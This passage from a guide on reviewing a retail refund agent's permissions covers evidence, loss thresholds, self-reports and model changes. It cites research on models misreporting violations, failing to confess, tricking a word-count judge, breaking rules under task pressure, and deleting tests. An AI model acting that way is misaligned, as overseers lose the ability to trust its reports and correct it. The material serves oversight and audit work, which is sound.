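An auditor's other business can also affect its independence, which is the issue in the dispute over the consulting firm Accenture's business ties with Anthropic. A firm that earns money from a developer through other work could lose that income if it writes a critical report, even if it does the review for free. The retailer should therefore ask the auditor to disclose all its income from the retailer and the model's developer, not just the audit fee.

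An auditor who refuses payment avoids one pressure but can do less work and still has no right of access. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, the top principal grade goes to auditors who are paid by a third party and can enforce their access. They note that such auditors barely exist for AI agents. A regulator is unlikely to appoint one for a retailer's refunds, though an insurer that covers the losses might.

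If the retailer has to pay the auditor, it can still weaken the link between the fee and the findings. It can agree on a fixed fee in advance and have its finance committee, rather than the team that runs the agent, choose the auditor. The contract can let the auditor get the ledger directly from the payment processor, choose the sample, and record any request the retailer refuses. It should also let the auditor extend the work if a coverage test fails, since an auditor limited to two days would have to report on whatever the retailer handed over.

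## Weigh the evidence and decide: renew, narrow, suspend or let lapse

An auditor's report alone isn't enough to decide whether an agent keeps its permissions. On day 90, the retailer's agent can pay refunds, send emails and read the loyalty-scheme database. The retailer should decide on each permission separately, because clean refund records are little help in judging the emails.

### Four questions for each permission

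The reviewer starts with the verdict on whether the renewal claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable. The reviewer then considers how much harm the agent could do before the next review, whether anyone could reverse that harm, and what the operator would lose without the permission.

The reviewer can then renew the permission on the same terms, narrow it (for example, by reducing a limit), suspend it while somebody investigates, or let it lapse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping suspended and retired agents on the register, with a separate status for each, so that ending an agent's access doesn't also delete its records.

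| Verdict | Small or reversible harm | Large harm that is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Renew | Renew, and keep the limits that other systems enforce |
| Undecidable | Renew for a shorter term and add the missing record | Narrow to the actions that the records cover, or suspend |
| Contradicted | Narrow, and fix the cause | Suspend until somebody has fixed the cause |

If the operator would lose almost nothing without the permission, it should let the permission lapse whatever the verdict. If it would lose a lot, it has a good reason to look for a narrower version, but the size of that loss is not evidence about how the agent behaved.

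Security advisers weigh size and reversibility differently. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber advises requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible, including payments and external communications. If the refund agent sends five emails for every refund, staff would have to approve 72,000 emails in 90 days, or 800 a day. They would probably soon be approving them without reading them.

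In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, warns that requiring human approval for every action that touches live systems makes agents nearly useless during incidents. He would match controls to the possible impact and keep human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise allows standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. A $20 refund is hard to recover, but the loss is small, so for small payments the total amount at risk seems a better guide than reversibility.

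### Who bears the cost of missing evidence

Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks evidence either way, and leaves the question open. If the permission lapses, staff have to do the agent's work and customers wait longer. If it continues, any harm from refunds falls mostly on the retailer, which can reasonably risk its own money. Harm from emails may fall on a customer whose details the agent sends to a stranger, and that customer has no say in the renewal. Letting the permission lapse is therefore the fairer default when outsiders would bear the harm.

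The retailer chooses which records to keep, so renewing the agent's permissions when records are missing would also give its team an incentive to keep fewer.

Automatic lapse can cost more than it saves. If staff would need five minutes for each of the 12,000 refunds, at $30 an hour, doing without the agent for 90 days would cost $30,000. If a faulty agent would pay out $200,000 improperly in that time, lapse is cheaper on average only when the chance of such a fault exceeds 30,000 / 200,000 = 15%. For a fault that would cost $2 million, the threshold is 1.5%.

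In ordinary review software, a setting determines what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond. According to Microsoft's *Create access reviews for groups and apps*, an administrator can set the software to leave access unchanged, remove it, approve it or follow the software's own recommendation. A reviewer can also answer "Don't know", in which case the person keeps their access and the software logs the answer, according to Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews*. Microsoft describes these reviews for people's accounts, but an operator that applied the same rule to agents would renew an agent's permissions whenever the reviewer couldn't decide.

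An undecidable verdict doesn't show that the agent did wrong either, since the missing record might have cleared it. In the earlier reconciliation example, a reviewer who blamed the agent for every payout missing from its log would have been wrong about two of them, which an employee had issued.

The better response is to reduce the uncertainty or the harm a wrong decision could do. A shorter term limits how much the agent can do before the next review, and a smaller scope limits the harm of each action. Adding the missing record may let the next reviewer decide. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses agents' access to online platforms, proposes notice, a chance to fix the problem, an appeal and recertification when a risk is disputed or fixable. The retailer could give the agent's team 30 days to add the record. If it is still missing after that, the permission should lapse, because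 repeated short renewals would have the same effect as a long one.

### Deciding the refund agent's case

The reviewer sampled 600 of the 12,000 refunds and found no violations. Tests with planted files suggest that reviewers catch 80% of violations, so the 95% upper bound is

(1 − 0.05^(1/600)) / 0.8 = 0.62%,

or about 75 refunds. At the $200 limit, those would cost $15,000.

The agent's log is also missing 12 payouts. In the earlier example, extra fields in other records explained most of them. Suppose here that nobody recorded those fields, so all 12 remain unexplained. Counting each as improper at the full $200 adds $2,400, bringing the total to up to 87 improper refunds, at a cost of up to $17,400.

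The reviewer has not proven a violation, so the evidence does not contradict the claim. Whether the evidence supports the claim depends on how much loss the retailer decided in advance to tolerate.

| Tolerated loss in 90 days | Improper refunds allowed, at $200 each | Verdict | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 125 | Supported | Renew for 90 days on the same terms, and start recording the missing fields |
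| $10,000 | 50 | Undecidable | Lower the limit to $100, or review more refunds first |
| $2,000 | 10 | Undecidable | Have staff approve each refund before the agent pays it |

With a $100 limit, 87 improper refunds would cost at most $8,700, and staff would handle the larger requests. Alternatively, the reviewer could read another 580 files, which would take about 97 hours. If all 1,180 were clean, they would support the $10,000 claim. Reading more files doesn't give the agent a second chance to pass by luck, because 600 clean reviews could never have supported that claim.

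At $2,000, the 12 unexplained payouts alone exceed the 10 allowed. Even if somebody explained them all, the reviewer would still need around 4,000 clean reviews, so checking refunds before payment is more practical.

The 80% catch rate is an estimate from 50 planted files. If the true rate is 67%, the low end of the range, the possible total rises to 101 refunds and $20,200. That is still below the $25,000 limit, so the verdict holds, but it would not hold if the limit were $18,000.

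The evidence on emails is worse. The agent may reply to customers without approval, but an employee must approve each attachment before the agent sends it. The mail gateway recorded one attachment sent from the agent's own account, but the authorisation server's complete log has no approval for it. This contradicts the claim that every attachment was approved.

The retailer should suspend the agent's permission to send attachments, because nobody can recall a delivered email. In the worksheet for the earlier email case, Zhao recommends making the gateway check for an approval before delivery, and the retailer can restore the permission once that check works. The claim that the agent emailed only people who had written in is unaffected, so the retailer can renew the permission for plain replies if the records support that claim.

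A different tolerance would change this decision too. If the attachments were only customers' own receipts, the retailer might have decided in advance to accept up to five unapproved attachments. One violation would then be within the limit, and the agent could keep sending attachments while the retailer fixed the gateway. If the attachments could include other customers' invoices, a tolerance of zero would make more sense.

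The agent never used its permission to read the loyalty-scheme database, so the retailer removes that permission. The retailer's tolerance for loss hardly matters, because keeping the permission carries some risk and brings no benefit. If a December promotion needs access, the team can request it then.

For each decision, the retailer should write down the claim, the tolerance and when it was set, the evidence, who decided, the new scope and expiry date, and how the agent's team can challenge the result. Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that a decision record should also make clear what the decision doesn't establish. The refund verdict, for example, doesn't show that the agent was right when it refused customers.

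### What the agent's own reports are still good for

Cragg advises operators never to use an agent's account of its work as their record of that work. They can still use the account as a lead to check with an independent source. If the agent's log shows that the refund tool timed out just before an unexplained payout, the reviewer can ask the payment processor whether it received the same request twice, which could explain the payout.

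Self-reports also give staff a quick way to choose which cases to check first. If the agent marks 40 refunds as doubtful, staff can read those files in about seven hours and may find violations that a random sample would miss. They still need the random sample for the unmarked refunds. Fayyazi and colleagues found that some models often misreport their violations, so the lack of an admission is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules.

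An agent's admission against its own interest is more informative than a claim in its favour. However, if agents can only lose permissions by admitting problems, tuning and selection will favour agents that admit nothing. An operator who wants honest disclosure has to reward it, which seems to require giving some weight to what the agent says.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward disclosure in training. After its main answer, the model writes a separate "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed each one. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer.

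In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines that figure as a share of all cases, not just those with violations. The model therefore failed to confess to about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of the cases, and to 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might learn to confess honestly even when the judge is easy to fool. If a false denial would get past the judge half the time, confessing still earns more reward as long as the judge confirms a true confession more than half the time. This is plausible because verifying one fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. The researchers trained a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model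 learned to trick the judge by labelling its sentences with false word counts, yet by the end of training it confessed to nearly all of its failures.

A reviewer can therefore reward disclosures that are easy to check without trusting the agent. If the agent reports an improper refund on order 4471, the reviewer looks up the order and gives credit only if the records agree. A report that discloses no problems still gets no credit. This answers the argument for trusting self-reports, but it doesn't reveal what the agent leaves out. Barak and colleagues note that a model might confess honestly to the questions people ask but not to those they didn't think of. According to OpenAI, most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, and an agent can't disclose a mistake it doesn't recognize. These results come from OpenAI itself, which developed the method and calls it a proof of concept.

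The retailer can't copy the rule that admissions have no consequences, since an improper refund costs the same whether the agent reports it or someone else finds it. It can count disclosed and discovered violations equally, and treat a violation that the agent denied as two problems, the violation and the denial. It should also keep the credit for reporting small, or the agent may report trivial faults to earn it.

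### When the agent changes, old evidence may not apply

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current system. The 600 reviewed refunds will always be valid evidence about last quarter, but they may not apply to an agent with a new model. In Shajari's design, permissions shrink when the evidence behind them stops applying, and recover when new evidence arrives. Evidence can also stop applying because of a change outside the agent, such as a market crash unlike anything in a trading agent's tests. Shajari has tested the design only with a simulated broker.

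Even a small change to the prompt can change how an agent behaves. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. The models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in an internal document, but in 4.7% when the user stated it in the instructions. A retailer that moved its refund policy from the prompt to a document might therefore see its agent behave quite differently.

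Lee and colleagues also told the agent to keep going until the task was done and reminded it whenever it stopped. Violations of the rules in documents rose to 43.6%. In half of the violations caused by this pressure, the agent broke the rule before it received any reminder. These rates come from tasks with a built-in conflict and would be far too high as estimates for ordinary refunds.

Changing the model can change an agent's conduct even if the retailer keeps the same instructions. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran three models with the same rules, persona and memories of past decisions. Under pressure, the models followed the rules in 93.8%, 94.5% and 97.1% of runs. Two of the three swaps made a statistically significant difference, of 2.5 and 3.3 percentage points. The smaller difference was only just significant, and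 the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. All three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so asking the new agent whether it would follow policy would not have revealed the difference.

Some changes between versions are much larger. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Anthropic's Haiku 3 kept all the small tests that programmers had written inside their Python code, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. The effect of an upgrade can also depend on the harness. In *AgentSPEX* (2026), moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 lowered one coding agent's benchmark score by 1.2 points and another's by 6.8.

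Tool changes are a particular risk for agents that remember earlier work. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that after a silent change to a tool, agents with experience of the old version failed at most tasks, while agents without that experience mostly succeeded. Suppose the refund tool switches from cents to dollars. An agent that remembers entering 150 for a $1.50 refund would now pay $150, and the $200 limit would not stop it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends reapproving or rescoping permissions whenever somebody adds a tool or changes the format of an existing one.

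If the agent changed partway through the period, the reviewer should split the sample by version. Suppose the retailer installed a new model on day 60 and only 200 of the 600 reviewed refunds came after that. The upper bound for the new model is 1.9%, three times the original figure. At that rate, about 223 of the next 12,000 refunds would be improper. They could be worth up to $44,600, too much even for the retailer that tolerates $25,000. The retailer could lower the limit to $100 for two weeks. The new model would issue about 1,870 refunds in that time, enough for a fresh sample of 600.

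If every edit to the prompt voided the old evidence, a retailer that edits it weekly would never have any valid evidence. For small changes, a replay test takes less work. The retailer runs past requests through the new version, with payments switched off, and compares its decisions with the known correct ones. Assaraf similarly compares decisions across model versions. The test must include requests that the agent should refuse. The 600 clean refunds were all properly paid, so a new version that paid everybody would pass a test made only from them.

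*Soei* (2026) proposes automating this decision for coding agents. An agent gains more autonomy on each type of task by meeting set thresholds, and loses it if later tests or live results no longer meet them, for example after a model upgrade.

### Setting the review interval

The reviewer needs enough actions to sample, and the operator needs a review before the possible losses exceed its tolerance. With no violations found, the number of reviews needed is about

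3 / (catch rate × tolerated rate).

With a tolerated rate of 0.5% and a catch rate of 80%, 750 files need to be reviewed. The refund agent issues 133 refunds a day and produces that many files in less than six days, so staff time is the main constraint. At ten minutes a file, the reviews take 125 hours. Spread over 90 days, they average about 58 files a week.

An agent that changes suppliers' bank details ten times a month would need more than six years to reach 750 changes. No sensible review interval is long enough to collect a useful sample, so a person should check each change before it takes effect.

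The retailer can set the latest date for the next review by dividing the loss it will tolerate by the possible daily loss. The refund agent's possible loss of $17,400 over 90 days is $193 a day, which reaches $10,000 after 52 days and $25,000 after 129. This calculation assumes that the agent keeps behaving as it did. If a bad update made every refund improper, the retailer could lose up to $26,700 a day, and a quarterly review would come far too late. The retailer therefore also needs a daily spending cap and an alert for unusual totals.

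Events such as a new model, a new tool, a policy change or a sudden rise in complaints should trigger an early review. AWS also recommends immediate alerts when anyone changes an agent's permissions, so that the security team learns of the change before the next review.

### How reviews fail in practice

Reviewers can easily rubber-stamp permissions when the software recommends a decision. Microsoft's review tool recommends removing people who haven't signed in for 30 days, and a reviewer can accept its recommendations for everyone still on the list with one click. Timestamps often reveal rubber-stamping, for instance when somebody decides on 40 permissions in three minutes. A near-perfect approval rate is also a warning sign. The retailer can test for rubber-stamping by adding a permission that the reviewer ought to refuse.

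Asking for written reasons helps less than one might hope, because a required explanation can become a formality. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms issued to explain restrictions on content or accounts. Of these, 18 included no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule. The count is approximate because a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked its grades.

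A team may also choose the measure after seeing the results. If 87 improper refunds are possible and the retailer then sets its tolerance at 90, the verdict is worthless. A claim or tolerance suggests this if it is dated later than the data or differs from last quarter's without explanation. Brandes notes that a reader can't tell reasons written afterwards from rationalisation, so the reviewer should record the reasons at the time. The dates may also be unreliable. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues who had adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

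Sometimes the evidence exists and nobody uses it. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs of its agents' attacks but didn't catch the attacks. At the retailer, the signs of this would be unexplained payouts that stay open for weeks, or a planted violation that nobody reports.

The hardest mistake to avoid is extending a permission because the business depends on it. *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Security Assessment and Authorization* (OPM Office of the Inspector General, 2017) describes an example from before AI agents. OPM, the US government's personnel agency, had let the security authorisations of many computer systems expire. In April 2015 it extended them all, along with those due to expire by the end of fiscal year 2016, because it planned to move the systems to new data centres, which would require new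 authorisations anyway. It then abandoned the move, and many systems kept running in the old environment without a valid authorisation.

OPM later rushed to reauthorise 28 systems, but the inspectors found that the assessors had lacked accurate, complete information. OPM approved its main network for one year instead of the usual three because of known problems with the evidence. The shorter term was reasonable, but OPM did not properly track the weaknesses it had found, so the next reviewer had no reliable list of what still needed fixing.

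This failure shows up in an agent's records as repeated "temporary" extensions, justified by deadlines or workload rather than the agent's conduct. A retailer can make refusing renewal more realistic by having staff process refunds without the agent for one day each quarter. If they can't keep up, the retailer learns before the next review that it isn't ready to suspend the agent, and it has time to train more people.
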